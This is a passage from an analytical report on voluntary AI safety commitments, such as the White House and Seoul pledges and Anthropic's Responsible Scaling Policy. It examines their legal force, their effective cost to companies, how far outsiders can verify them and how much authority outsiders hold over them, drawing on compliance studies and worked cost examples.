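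A personal post defending the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also admits that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quoted an earlier explanation of such commitments, which promised delays "if needed" and did not make them conditional on rivals delaying too.

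If Anthropic would have rewritten the promise as soon as it became hard to keep, the old version was never very deep, and removing it changed less than critics fear. But a promise that a company can revise may still affect its behaviour. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise. In May 2025 it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold for weapons risks, so it strengthened its security and its defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic counts the policy's role as a "forcing function" among its past successes. The company might have taken the same precautions without a policy, but this is probably the best evidence that a framework has changed what a company did.

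### What the law adds

A law can give companies a stronger reason to keep the promises they publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

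A firm promise such as "we will pause" can therefore rise from 3 to 4 for obligation if the act covers the company that made it. The act does much less for a discretionary sentence such as "we may pause", because a company can follow it without pausing. This gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". The act does not explain xAI's switch to "may", however, because xAI made that change a month before the act became law.

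The act does require a framework to describe the thresholds that the company uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but companies still choose those thresholds. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute, but some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions.

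Companies can also limit which promises the law covers. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework mainly covers models that the company releases to outsiders, and its harm thresholds are close to those in the act. The scaling policy covers more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. If a court accepted this division, the promises about the worst outcomes would remain voluntary.

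Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what counts as a violation. A failure to provide "appropriate" security would be harder to prove than a missed publication date. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to describe their tests and safeguards "in detail" and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The rules against deceptive statements are harder to use against a broken promise. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, which describes a model and its test results. The Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the promise was misleading, while under a law like California's, which was not yet in force, the state could rely on the broken promise itself.

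Under deception rules, a company also takes on more legal risk by writing a more precise framework, even if it promises nothing beyond its existing practice. In its framework, xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", whereas Amazon names encryption standards that an investigator could check.

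## How much do the pledges cost companies beyond what they already planned?

The pledges probably cost the leading companies little beyond what they had already planned. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and several of the White House commitments described things large AI developers were already doing in July 2023. Companies without such frameworks or practices had more to do. The Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model could cost more than all the other provisions together, or nothing, depending on how likely a company is to build a model it has to withhold.

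### Nominal and effective cost

Let x be the effort that a company puts into a safety measure, and c(x) the cost of that effort. If a provision requires effort r, then

nominal cost = c(r)

If the company would have made effort b without the pledge, then

effective cost = max(0, c(r) − c(b))

The effective cost can't be negative, because a company that already planned to do more than the pledge requires saves no money by signing.

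Suppose a pledge requires two invented companies, Cedar and Elm, to run tests that cost $11 million a year. Cedar had already planned to spend $10 million a year on these tests, and Elm had planned to spend $2 million. The nominal cost of the pledge is $11 million for each company, but the effective cost is $1 million for Cedar and $9 million for Elm. A company that had planned to spend $12 million would have no effective cost.

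Planned spending counts towards the baseline only if it pays for what the pledge requires. If Cedar had planned to spend its $10 million on checking whether its chatbot gets facts right, and the pledge concerns biological weapons, the effective cost is close to the full $11 million.

A vague provision has no single value of r. If "significant attention" to a risk could mean $1 million or $11 million of tests, Elm's effective cost could be anything from zero to $9 million. Because Elm decides how to interpret the provision, the safest assumption is the lowest figure.

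### Promises that apply only in some circumstances

A company pays nothing for the Seoul promise to stop until it has a model that its safeguards cannot make safe enough. The expected cost is therefore

p × L

where p is the chance that the company will have to withhold a model and L is what it would lose by doing so.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that what it calls OpenAI's "GPT-5 bundle" earned about $6 billion in revenue and cost about $4 billion to run, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. The next table uses $2 billion for L, on the assumption that a company would lose that much by withholding a major model.

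| Chance of having to withhold the model | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | $2 million |
| 1% | $20 million |
| 10% | $200 million |
| 50% | $1 billion |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the company influences this when it sets its thresholds. For Birch, the invented company that would stop only if a model would probably kill a million people, the chance of having to stop is close to zero.

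The $2 billion figure is also rough. It may be too high, because some customers would keep paying for the company's older models. A company that stopped early would also save other expenses, and Epoch AI thinks the bundle only about broke even once all four types of cost in its analysis are included. But the figure leaves out customers who would switch permanently to a rival and investors who would lose confidence.

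This is only the nominal cost, because a company might have withheld the model anyway, out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. If the chance of having such a model is 10%, and the company would have withheld it in 80% of those cases without any pledge, the pledge changes the decision in only the remaining 20%. The expected effective cost is then 10% × 20% × $2 billion, or $40 million instead of $200 million.

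Five of the eight White House commitments cover only models more powerful than the existing frontier, so their expected cost also depends on how likely a company is to release such a model. If a company has a 20% chance of releasing one next year, a $1 million test of that model has an expected cost of $200,000.

### What testing, security and delay cost

Outside testing is cheap by these companies' standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of outside assessment for AI developers. It loosely estimates that the lowest would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more. The top two, which involve continuous access and specialised technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to these numbers.

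Neither pledge requires an audit of this kind, and a few weeks of external red-teaming could cost much less. Even a $600,000 audit would be 0.03% of the $2 billion gross profit in Epoch AI's estimate. If withholding a model would forfeit that profit, a 1-in-2,000 chance of having to do so has the same expected cost as a $1 million audit.

However, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that accurate tests of models' hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build, because larger tests use more computing power.

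Cost estimates for the EU's AI Act depend heavily on what they include. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the European Commission expected the law to add 6–10% to investment in developing high-risk AI systems, while a study it commissioned put the increase at up to 17%. These estimates are for systems such as hiring software, not frontier models. The Commission's figure also includes the cost of proving compliance, which the voluntary pledges mostly don't require.

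The work needed to protect model weights depends heavily on the standard. Anthropic (2023) expected the next level of its own policy, which included unusually strong security, to take "intense research and engineering effort". The White House standard is much looser, and a company that already protected its weights as carefully as its most valuable trade secrets probably had little to add.

Delaying a model's release can cost a company far more than the tests themselves. If a model would earn $50 million a week in gross profit, three extra weeks of testing could cost up to $150 million. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) acknowledged that Google DeepMind's stronger safeguards might slow innovation and make its models less widely available.

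The White House text sets no minimum testing time. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, points out that the text also doesn't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore keep the red-teaming promise without delaying a release.

### How to estimate what a company would have done

Nobody can directly observe what a company would have done without its pledge. People who rate climate pledges face the same problem. The simplest estimate of this baseline is what the company was doing when it signed. Downs and colleagues suggest using either this or a projection of the trend before signing, and call both methods crude.

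A company's practices when it signed a pledge are a poor baseline if they were already changing. A company that had doubled its testing budget every year would probably have increased it again without the pledge, so later increases are weak evidence of the pledge's effect. In principle, the baseline could be projected from the earlier trend, but most frontier developers had only a few years of relevant history when they signed, so the projection would be uncertain.

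A company's stated plans give a better idea of where it was heading. OpenAI (2023) described its work on a Preparedness Framework in an October 2023 update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, almost seven months before Seoul. But companies can announce plans because they know a pledge is coming, or announce plans they never carry out. In the second case, the baseline is too high, so the pledge looks shallower than it was.

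Comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign would be more convincing if there were enough such companies, but most leading American developers signed both pledges. In Wang and colleagues' study, the companies that signed the White House commitments first tend to score higher. That doesn't show that signing early helped, because the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest AI developers dominate, and they would probably have scored well anyway.

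One possible comparison is xAI, which never signed the 2023 White House commitments and released Grok 4 without a model card. But xAI differs from its rivals in many other ways, and one case is weak evidence. Companies that do not sign may also copy those that do, which would make the pledge seem less effective than it was.

If many companies publish something shortly before a deadline, the deadline probably had some influence. But other events around the same time may also have influenced them. The EU's AI Act, for example, came into force in August 2024, between the Seoul summit and the Paris deadline. A deadline may also affect only when companies act, not whether they act.

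Companies could make a pledge's effect easier to measure by describing their existing practices and plans on the day they sign. Wang and colleagues recommend a report six months later that makes clear whether a company changed its behaviour because of its commitments. By then, though, companies have a reason to credit the pledge with everything they have done since. When MLex asked the original White House signatories what steps they had taken, all except Inflection gave details, but a list of steps doesn't show which ones a company would have taken anyway.

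### Company practice before the White House commitments

White House officials acknowledged in July 2023 that some companies had already put some of the commitments into practice, according to *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023). Another official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo "in some cases", according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the companies might already be following most of the commitments.

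The evidence is clearest for red-teaming. Diamond wrote that most of the companies already did it internally, but the companies had never all committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. Some may already have used outside testers without promising to.

The promise to establish or join a forum was easy for four of the seven companies. Ee and O'Brien note that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement. The four companies had almost certainly been planning it before they signed. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founding members, so they had more to do to keep the promise. Amazon and Meta later joined.

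The White House text lets companies meet the pledge to reward people who report flaws by adding AI systems to their "existing bug bounty programs". Watermarking was probably a bigger change. FedScoop reported that the White House cyber adviser Anne Neuberger was still urging companies to consider it in April 2023. The July text refers to watermarking systems that companies had yet to develop.

How well companies secure their model weights is hard to establish. Wang and colleagues found so little public evidence that eleven of the sixteen signatories scored 0% on weight security, and the average was 17%. Some companies may have had good security that they didn't disclose, so the scores can't serve as a baseline for measuring what the pledges added.

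The table gives a rough judgement of effective cost for the seven companies that signed in July.

| Commitment | Likely effective cost |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Close to zero for most companies |
| External red-teaming | Close to zero for companies that already used outside testers, and up to the full price of the tests for others |
| Joining a forum | Small, especially for the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum |
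| Weight security | Unknown |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Small where a company already had a bounty programme |
| Watermarking and detection tools | Probably above zero for most companies, and possibly the largest of the eight |
| Public reporting | Small for companies that already published information about their models |
| Research on societal risks | Close to zero, because existing research could count |
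| Helping with society's challenges | Close to zero, because ordinary products could count |

For the September signatories that mostly did not build models, even the nominal cost was low.

### Company practice before Seoul

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The promise to publish a framework required almost nothing new of these three companies.

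| Company | First framework | Days before the Seoul summit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | 245 |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | 155 |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | 4 |

OpenAI's own update on its Bletchley and Seoul commitments, published three days before the Paris summit, supports this. Its section on managing frontier risk opens with the framework from December 2023 (OpenAI, 2025).

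The cybersecurity company NCC Group generalised too far from the early adopters when it commented, in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development*, that the main Seoul outcomes matched the "current practices of most frontier AI companies". That may be true of managing risk in general, but only three of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* described the testing of frontier models at the time as "more of an ad hoc process".

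An existing framework didn't necessarily contain everything Seoul required. Anthropic's policy was close because it already included a commitment to pause, but Google DeepMind's first version was further away. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the document often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and that it didn't yet connect safeguards to test results. The Seoul text required explicit processes and a promise to stop, so it probably required more of Google DeepMind than its framework contained.

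Google DeepMind published a new version of its safety framework on February 4, 2025, the week before the Paris summit (Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported it that day). The company may have been responding to the Seoul pledge. But it had already said in May 2024 that it would revise the framework periodically and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025, so it might have published the update at about the same time without the pledge.

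The other thirteen original signatories had no published framework when they signed. Seven of them had one by March 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. All three early adopters therefore met the promise to publish, compared with just over half of the companies that had to do something new to meet it. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, although the companies that failed to publish were also mostly smaller or further from the frontier.

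The timing suggests that the pledge affected the seven companies that did publish. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three policies, and by March 2025 its list had grown to twelve. The AI Act also gave companies a reason to write frameworks, and some may have planned to follow Anthropic and OpenAI anyway, but it seems unlikely that all seven would have published within ten months if nobody had asked them to.

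The other two frameworks on the list are from Magic and Nvidia. The British government added both companies as signatories three days before the deadline, so they had probably already decided to write a framework when their names became public.

The seven companies took on very different commitments. In the December 2025 version of its comparison, METR found that all of their frameworks except Cohere's included conditions for halting deployment, but only those of G42, Meta and Microsoft included conditions for halting development. The pledge may have led these three to make a new promise that could one day be very expensive. It may have required little more of Cohere than the time to write its framework and carry out the practices described there.

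### Did companies act early because they expected a pledge?

A company that knows a pledge is coming may change its behaviour before it signs. Using its practice on the day of signing as the baseline then understates the pledge's cost. Suppose Elm was spending $2 million on testing in April, heard about the negotiations in May, and had raised its spending to $10 million by the time it signed in July. An $11 million requirement adds $1 million to Elm's July spending but $9 million to its April spending.

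Companies had advance notice. The talks that produced the White House commitments began in May 2023, Diamond reported, and Neuberger had raised watermarking a month earlier. The British government announced its first AI summit in June 2023, before any of the three early frameworks existed. At that summit in November, governments agreed to hold more summits.

Anthropic linked its policy to British efforts. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it welcomed the government's support for such policies, agreed that they were important and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt them. It wrote that "this motivated the publication" of its own policy, but "this" could refer to the government's support, Anthropic's own view or both.

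There are good reasons to think Anthropic would have acted anyway. METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic credited it with inspiring its approach. The companies also helped bring about the summits. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the British prime minister in May 2023 and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Companies that wanted governments to act on these risks may have wanted frameworks for the same reasons.

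The objection is strongest for Google DeepMind, which published its framework four days before Seoul. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, another forum post, expresses hope that the company was rushing to publish before the summit and would soon share something stronger. That was a guess. The company's researchers had already built a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and tried them on its models, so although the summit may well have set the publication date, the work behind the framework must have started earlier. In that case, the pledge added only the cost of finishing the framework sooner.

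One way to account for companies acting on a pledge before they sign it is to calculate the effective cost twice, first against their practice at signing and then against their practice before they could have known about the pledge. For the promise to publish a framework, a May 2024 baseline gives an effective cost of about zero for the three early adopters, while a May 2023 baseline gives the full cost of a framework for every signatory. The higher figure includes the effect of everything governments did between those dates and anything the companies would have done on their own, so it is an upper limit on what Seoul itself could have caused.

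### Can a pledge that adds nothing today prevent a later retreat?

A company's baseline can fall after it signs a pledge. Competition might make it want to cut testing that it once did willingly, and its promise to continue could then become costly. In the next example, a pledge requires $11 million of testing a year.

| Year | What the company would have spent without the pledge | Effective cost |
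|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12 million | $0 |
| 2025 | $11 million | $0 |
| 2026 | $8 million | $3 million |
| 2027 | $5 million | $6 million |

This pledge would look shallow if measured in 2024 alone, but it adds $9 million of testing over four years. The objection is therefore right in principle, and a baseline should cover the whole period of a pledge.

Some evidence suggests that the baseline for testing has fallen. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* cites a Financial Times report that testing took six months for GPT-4, but some testers of OpenAI's later o3 model had less than a week. Axios reported a similar change in July 2026, when some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks before a release. Less time does not always mean less testing, since companies can automate tests and reuse those they built for earlier models. But some of the testers thought they had too little time.

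A pledge can only keep a company from falling below the level the pledge requires. A promise to test every model for at least four weeks would have required no extra testing of GPT-4, but it would have added three weeks for a model that OpenAI wanted to test for one. The White House commitments could not have added those weeks, because a company could cut its testing from months to days without clearly breaking them.

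The Seoul promise to publish a framework sets a clear minimum. METR still listed all twelve frameworks in December 2025, so no company had withdrawn its framework, although perhaps none had wanted to.

Anthropic's promise at Seoul to stop if its safeguards cannot make a model safe req​uired very little beyond the company's existing plans at first, because its own policy already contained a commitment to pause. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment, which makes it less likely to hold back a dangerous model of its own accord. The Seoul promise, if it still applies, therefore probably now requires more of the company beyond its own plans. Signing at Seoul did not prevent Anthropic from changing its policy, and nobody will know whether it would prevent a release until Anthropic has a model that its safeguards cannot make safe.

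## Which provisions can outsiders check?

Outsiders can mostly check what companies promised to publish, but not what they promised to do internally. For example, anyone can see whether a Seoul signatory has put a safety framework on its website, but outsiders need the company's help to find out who has access to its unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, so its scores measure openness as well as compliance.

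### A scale based on evidence

The verifiability scale ranks provisions by the evidence an outsider would need to confirm that a company had kept its promise. A provision with several parts gets the score of the part that is hardest to check. A company's statement that it kept a promise does not count as proof, unless the promise was to make that statement. One coder assigned the scores in the table, which covers the main provisions of both texts.

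| Score | Evidence needed | White House provisions | Seoul provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A public document | Report on significant releases; disclose testing procedures; establish or join a forum; reward reports of flaws | Publish a safety framework; set thresholds; describe safeguards; set out processes; explain changes of approach; explain the role of outsiders |
| 3 | A test that anyone can run on a released product | Mark audio and visual content; build detection tools | None |
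| 2 | Access or information that the company gives to particular outsiders | Store weights securely; share information about risks | Share more with trusted actors |
| 1 | Records inside the company | Red-team major releases; cover five kinds of risk; limit access to weights; detect insider threats | Assess risks before deployment; check models against thresholds; stop if safeguards cannot work; invest in these abilities |
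| 0 | No evidence would settle the question | Manage the risks of AI | None |

A score of 4 means outsiders can see whether a document exists and covers what it should, but they may be unable to tell whether it is accurate. For example, a company's report on a new model could leave out a weakness that its staff had found.

A researcher can check whether a company marks its AI-generated images by generating one and inspecting the file. This is easiest when the mark is metadata in a common format, which anyone can read with a public tool. An invisible watermark is harder to check because the researcher usually has to rely on the company's own detector.

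At level 2, the company decides which outsiders can check. It could hire a security firm to try to steal its model weights, and the firm would learn something about how well they are protected. If a company warns a government agency about a new risk, the agency knows about the warning, but the public may not.

Red-teaming scores 1 because outsiders who test a released model can't tell whether its developer tested it before release. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders don't know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies test for. Outside experts who took part in the red-teaming can confirm their own work but not what the company's staff did.

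The Seoul promise to stop is also at level 1. If a company trained a model that its safeguards could not make safe enough, it might abandon the project, as promised, or keep the model for internal use, and outsiders might not be able to tell which. They could test the model if the company released it, but the promise also covers development.

A precise promise can be hard to check. The White House rule on who may access model weights and the promise to report on significant releases both score 3 for precision, but the rule scores 1 for verifiability and the reporting promise scores 4. In the Seoul text, all six provisions that score 4 for verifiability are promises to write something down. The promises to assess models, apply thresholds and stop all score 1.

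### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise.

The study used only information that companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024. The researchers gathered blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish.

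The rule also excluded evidence that outsiders could have obtained. Apple scored 0 on marking images because it had said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it did. Anyone with access to the feature could have generated an image and checked its metadata.

Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship, even if the commitments did not clearly cover it. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model. The July text covers models more powerful overall than GPT-4, which Phi-4 probably was not, so Microsoft would not necessarily have broken its promise by failing to publish a report on it.

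Some indicators are also stricter than the commitment's text. Companies promised to set up rewards for reporting flaws or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. The study scored these as two separate indicators, so a company that did only one scored 50% even though it had kept its promise. Eight companies did at least one. Counting either as enough would raise the average for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

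### The results

The companies averaged 53% across the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had at least 15 months to act and publish.

All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, since they had agreed to let the institute test their models. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered all five kinds of risk in the White House text.

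Weight security had the lowest average score. The published study reports it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, probably because Palantir was scored in two ways. An appendix to an earlier version by Wang and colleagues gives Palantir all three points by default because it does not develop frontier models, but the table of results gives it none. Without those points, the companies have 8 of a possible 48, or 17%, and eleven of them score 0%. With them, the average is 22.9%.

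Watermarking had the highest average, 92%. Fourteen companies got full marks, and Apple got no points. But only eight of the 16 signatories had models that produced audio or images. The other eight got all four points automatically, which accounts for 32 of the 59 points that companies earned on this commitment. The eight companies with relevant models still averaged about 84%, well above the average for any other commitment.

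The study scored companies inconsistently when a promise did not apply to them. A company with no image generator got full marks for watermarking, but most companies that build few models of their own got no marks for weight security. This makes the gap in scores between the two commitments look larger than it is.

### How closely the coders agreed

Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest and settled on a final score for each.

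The study reports neither how often each coder said yes nor kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If both coders said yes half the time, they would agree by chance in 50% of cases, and kappa would be (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.51. That assumption is plausible because about 53% of the final scores are yes. If both had said yes 70% of the time, kappa would be about 0.42.

Wang and colleagues call their raw agreement substantial, but that word conventionally means a kappa of at least 0.61. They blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording and on uneven detail in companies' documents. They also made their criteria more specific as disagreements came up, so the final scores may be more consistent than the first ones.

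The coders initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator, so their order means little. The 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large to come from coding disagreements alone.

Public documents do not prevent disputes either. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding reports of flaws, citing its 2023 announcement of its bug bounty. Transformer had treated the same programme as a failure to comply.

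### What a zero means

A company could get a zero for doing nothing, disclosing nothing, or disclosing too vaguely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. They write that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised disclosure, although the first also contains a narrower promise to disclose testing procedures.

A zero for public reporting is fairly good evidence that the company did not do what the indicator describes, because the failure is the absence of a report that outsiders could otherwise find. For weight security, a missing document shows only that the company has not described its security in public.

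Besides Palantir, ten companies scored 0% on weight security, for a total of 30 zeros. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues explain 17 of these zeros only by saying that they found no relevant evidence. They don't report evidence of poor security for any of the 30. IBM and Nvidia sell related security services, but they got zeros because they did not say clearly that they protected their own models in the same way.

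If the companies' disclosures are true, they met at least 17% of the weight-security indicators, but the study doesn't rule out that they met all of them. Although the 17% figure is a good measure of how much companies had disclosed publicly, it is a very poor estimate of how many had kept their promise.

Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection all described some internal red-teaming but got a zero for it because the researchers could not tell whether the tests covered the kinds of risk in the commitment. The companies may have tested too narrowly or described their tests too briefly.

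This ambiguity could also exaggerate the differences between companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Large AI developers have more staff to write technical reports and more reason to publish them, so they could score higher even if their conduct were no better.

A future study could reduce the problem by using separate codes for evidence that a company kept a promise, evidence that it broke one, and no evidence either way. It could also leave out companies to which a promise does not apply. The compliance rate would then come from fewer cases, but readers could see how many cases were unknown.

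### What companies told the Brennan Center

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tried asking the companies directly. In December 2024 it wrote to the 27 signatories of an accord on AI and elections reached at a security conference in Munich that February. It also asked companies that had signed the White House commitments what they had done to meet them.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates progress on the election accord but not on the White House commitments. It reports that 12 of the accord's 27 signatories replied to the center. The center published the replies, and those from Amazon (2025), Google, Inflection and Palantir discuss the White House commitments. Microsoft wrote only about elections, although the center had asked it about both agreements.

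Inflection's reply shows that a score can differ widely from what a company says it does. Wang and colleagues had given Inflection 0% for weight security, but the company wrote that it encrypts its model weights and lets only authorised staff handle them, after additional background checks. Inflection also wrote that it did not yet have a formal watermarking system, though it had scored 100% for watermarking because its flagship models do not generate audio or images.

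Inflection replied in January 2025, after the study's cut-off, and outsiders have no evidence for its claims beyond the company's own statements. But if it had published the same claims a month earlier, it would probably have met two of the three weight-security indicators, raising its score for that commitment from 0% to 67% without any change in its security.

Palantir wrote that it does not focus on developing the kind of models most of the commitments address. It also described a bug bounty, in place since 2019, that covers all its software. Wang and colleagues had given Palantir no credit for this programme because they found no mention of AI in it.

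The replies are sometimes weak evidence even of what the companies claim. Amazon answered the question about security mainly by describing how it protects customers' data, and did not mention its model weights. Google listed signing the Seoul commitments as progress on its White House promise to share information about risks, but signing them does not show that Google kept that promise.

Companies' published claims have similar problems. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only information beyond what was already public.

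Much like Wang and colleagues' zeros, the Brennan Center's ratings of the election accord do not distinguish inaction from a lack of information, but the center makes this explicit by labeling the category "Commitment not met or no information provided." *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which explains the method, reports that 65.5% of these ratings went to companies that had submitted no report. The rest went to companies whose reports did not address a commitment.

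Even a company that reports can get different ratings for the same promise, depending on how much detail it gives. In its answer to a US senator's request in May 2024, Google described a €25 million investment in media literacy and other specific projects, and the center rated its promise to educate the public as met. An update for the accord's website that September mentioned only general support for media literacy, and the center rated the same promise as partly met, although Google had not undone its investment.

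The center accepted all these claims without checking them. It concluded that outsiders often cannot verify companies' progress, because the accord set no common measures and gave nobody the right to audit claims. Asking companies directly can therefore reduce the number of unknowns, but it does not raise a promise's rating on the verifiability scale.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything about their security. A detailed list of defences would help a thief defeat them, and an account of how a company monitors its staff would help an insider avoid detection. Companies may also lack the authority to publish information they have shared with governments or other companies.

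Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure about security could weaken it, but argue that most companies could safely disclose more. At least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security. Anthropic said it had a programme to detect insider threats, and OpenAI described a service that controls which staff can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Since these companies published such facts, others probably could too.

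This argument is convincing for basic facts. Any serious thief will assume that a leading AI company watches for insider threats, so confirming it reveals almost nothing. But the argument does not prove the disclosures were harmless, because a company may not know what helped an attacker and may not announce a theft.

The White House text requires a "robust" programme, but confirming that a programme exists does not show that it works. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the programme monitors and which simulated thefts it has caught, and the same details would be the most useful to a real thief. An auditor or an evaluator working inside the company could examine them in confidence and publish only a verdict.

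Secrecy cannot explain all the low scores. A bug bounty works only if researchers know about it, yet eight companies got no credit for having one that covered their AI systems. Companies also have little reason to hide a programme that teaches the public about AI, but none of the 16 got credit for that promise. The study's strict scoring may partly explain the lack of credit for public education. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit because the fund's stated aim was to explain what AI can do, not its nature, limitations and impact.

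The Seoul text's exceptions for risk and commercial secrets make it harder to challenge a company that withholds information. Outsiders who have not seen the information cannot tell whether an exception applies, so they cannot distinguish a company with a good reason for withholding it from one with something to hide.

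## Has anyone outside the companies been given authority over the pledges?

Nobody outside the companies has the authority to decide whether they have kept the White House or Seoul commitments. Neither text names anyone to judge compliance, and no provision in either scores above 1 for delegation. In September 2026, six companies promised to have outside auditors check their safety controls. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave outside evaluators more access and some freedom to publish. But the companies still decide whether they have complied.

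### Looking, publishing and deciding

Outsiders can have three powers over a pledge. They can look at the evidence, publish what they saw, or decide whether the company kept the pledge.

Alder, the invented company, considers a model intolerable if it raises biology students' success rate by 10 percentage points or more. Suppose Alder's staff measure a rise of 8 points for a new model, and an outside laboratory repeats the trial and measures 14. If the laboratory may only examine the model, it reports its result to Alder's managers, who can release the model without telling anyone else. If the laboratory may publish its result, customers and governments hear about the dispute, but Alder can insist that its own trial was better. If the laboratory may decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, Alder has to accept that it has.

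Delegation in the full sense requires giving an outside body the power to decide. That power scores 3 or 4 on the delegation scale, or 2 if the company can ignore the decision. The power to inspect scores 0 on its own.

Critics can publish verdicts based on public evidence without a company's permission, as Wang and colleagues did. Such verdicts can embarrass the company, but they aren't delegation, because the company never agreed to give the critics a role.

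### Delegation in the White House and Seoul texts

The table lists the provisions that come closest to giving outsiders a role. Every other provision in the two texts scores 0. A single coder assigned the scores.

| Text | Provision | Words about outsiders | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Red-team major releases | "independent domain experts" | 0 |
| | Share information about risks | "among companies and governments" | 0 |
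| | Reward reports of flaws | "third-party discovery" | 0 |
| | Establish or join a forum | "shared standards" | 1 |
| | Engage with governments and others | "will engage closely with governments" | 1 |
| | Work on a common framework | "standards-setting bodies" | 1 |
| Seoul | Share more with trusted actors | "home governments or appointed body" | 0 |
| | Explain the role of outsiders | "how, if at all" | 0 |
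| | Consider evaluation results | "independent third-party evaluators" | 1 |
| | Take input from trusted actors | "input from trusted actors" | 1 |
| | Align with international agreements | "international agreements" | 1 |
| | Contribute to and consider best practice | "international standards" | 1 |

The averages are 0.13 for the White House text and 0.17 for the Seoul text, a difference of one provision out of 24.

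The independent experts in the White House text have no say over whether a company kept its promise and no right to publish. The forum's score is a closer call, because the forum could write detailed safety rules that its members are free to ignore, which would justify a 2. It scores 1 because a forum can consist entirely of AI companies, as the Frontier Model Forum did when four of the signatories founded it.

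Governments have a larger role in the Seoul text, but only in provisions that use "should". The score for the provision on international agreements would rise to 2 if governments agreed on detailed thresholds, because they would then be writing rules that companies are advised to follow.

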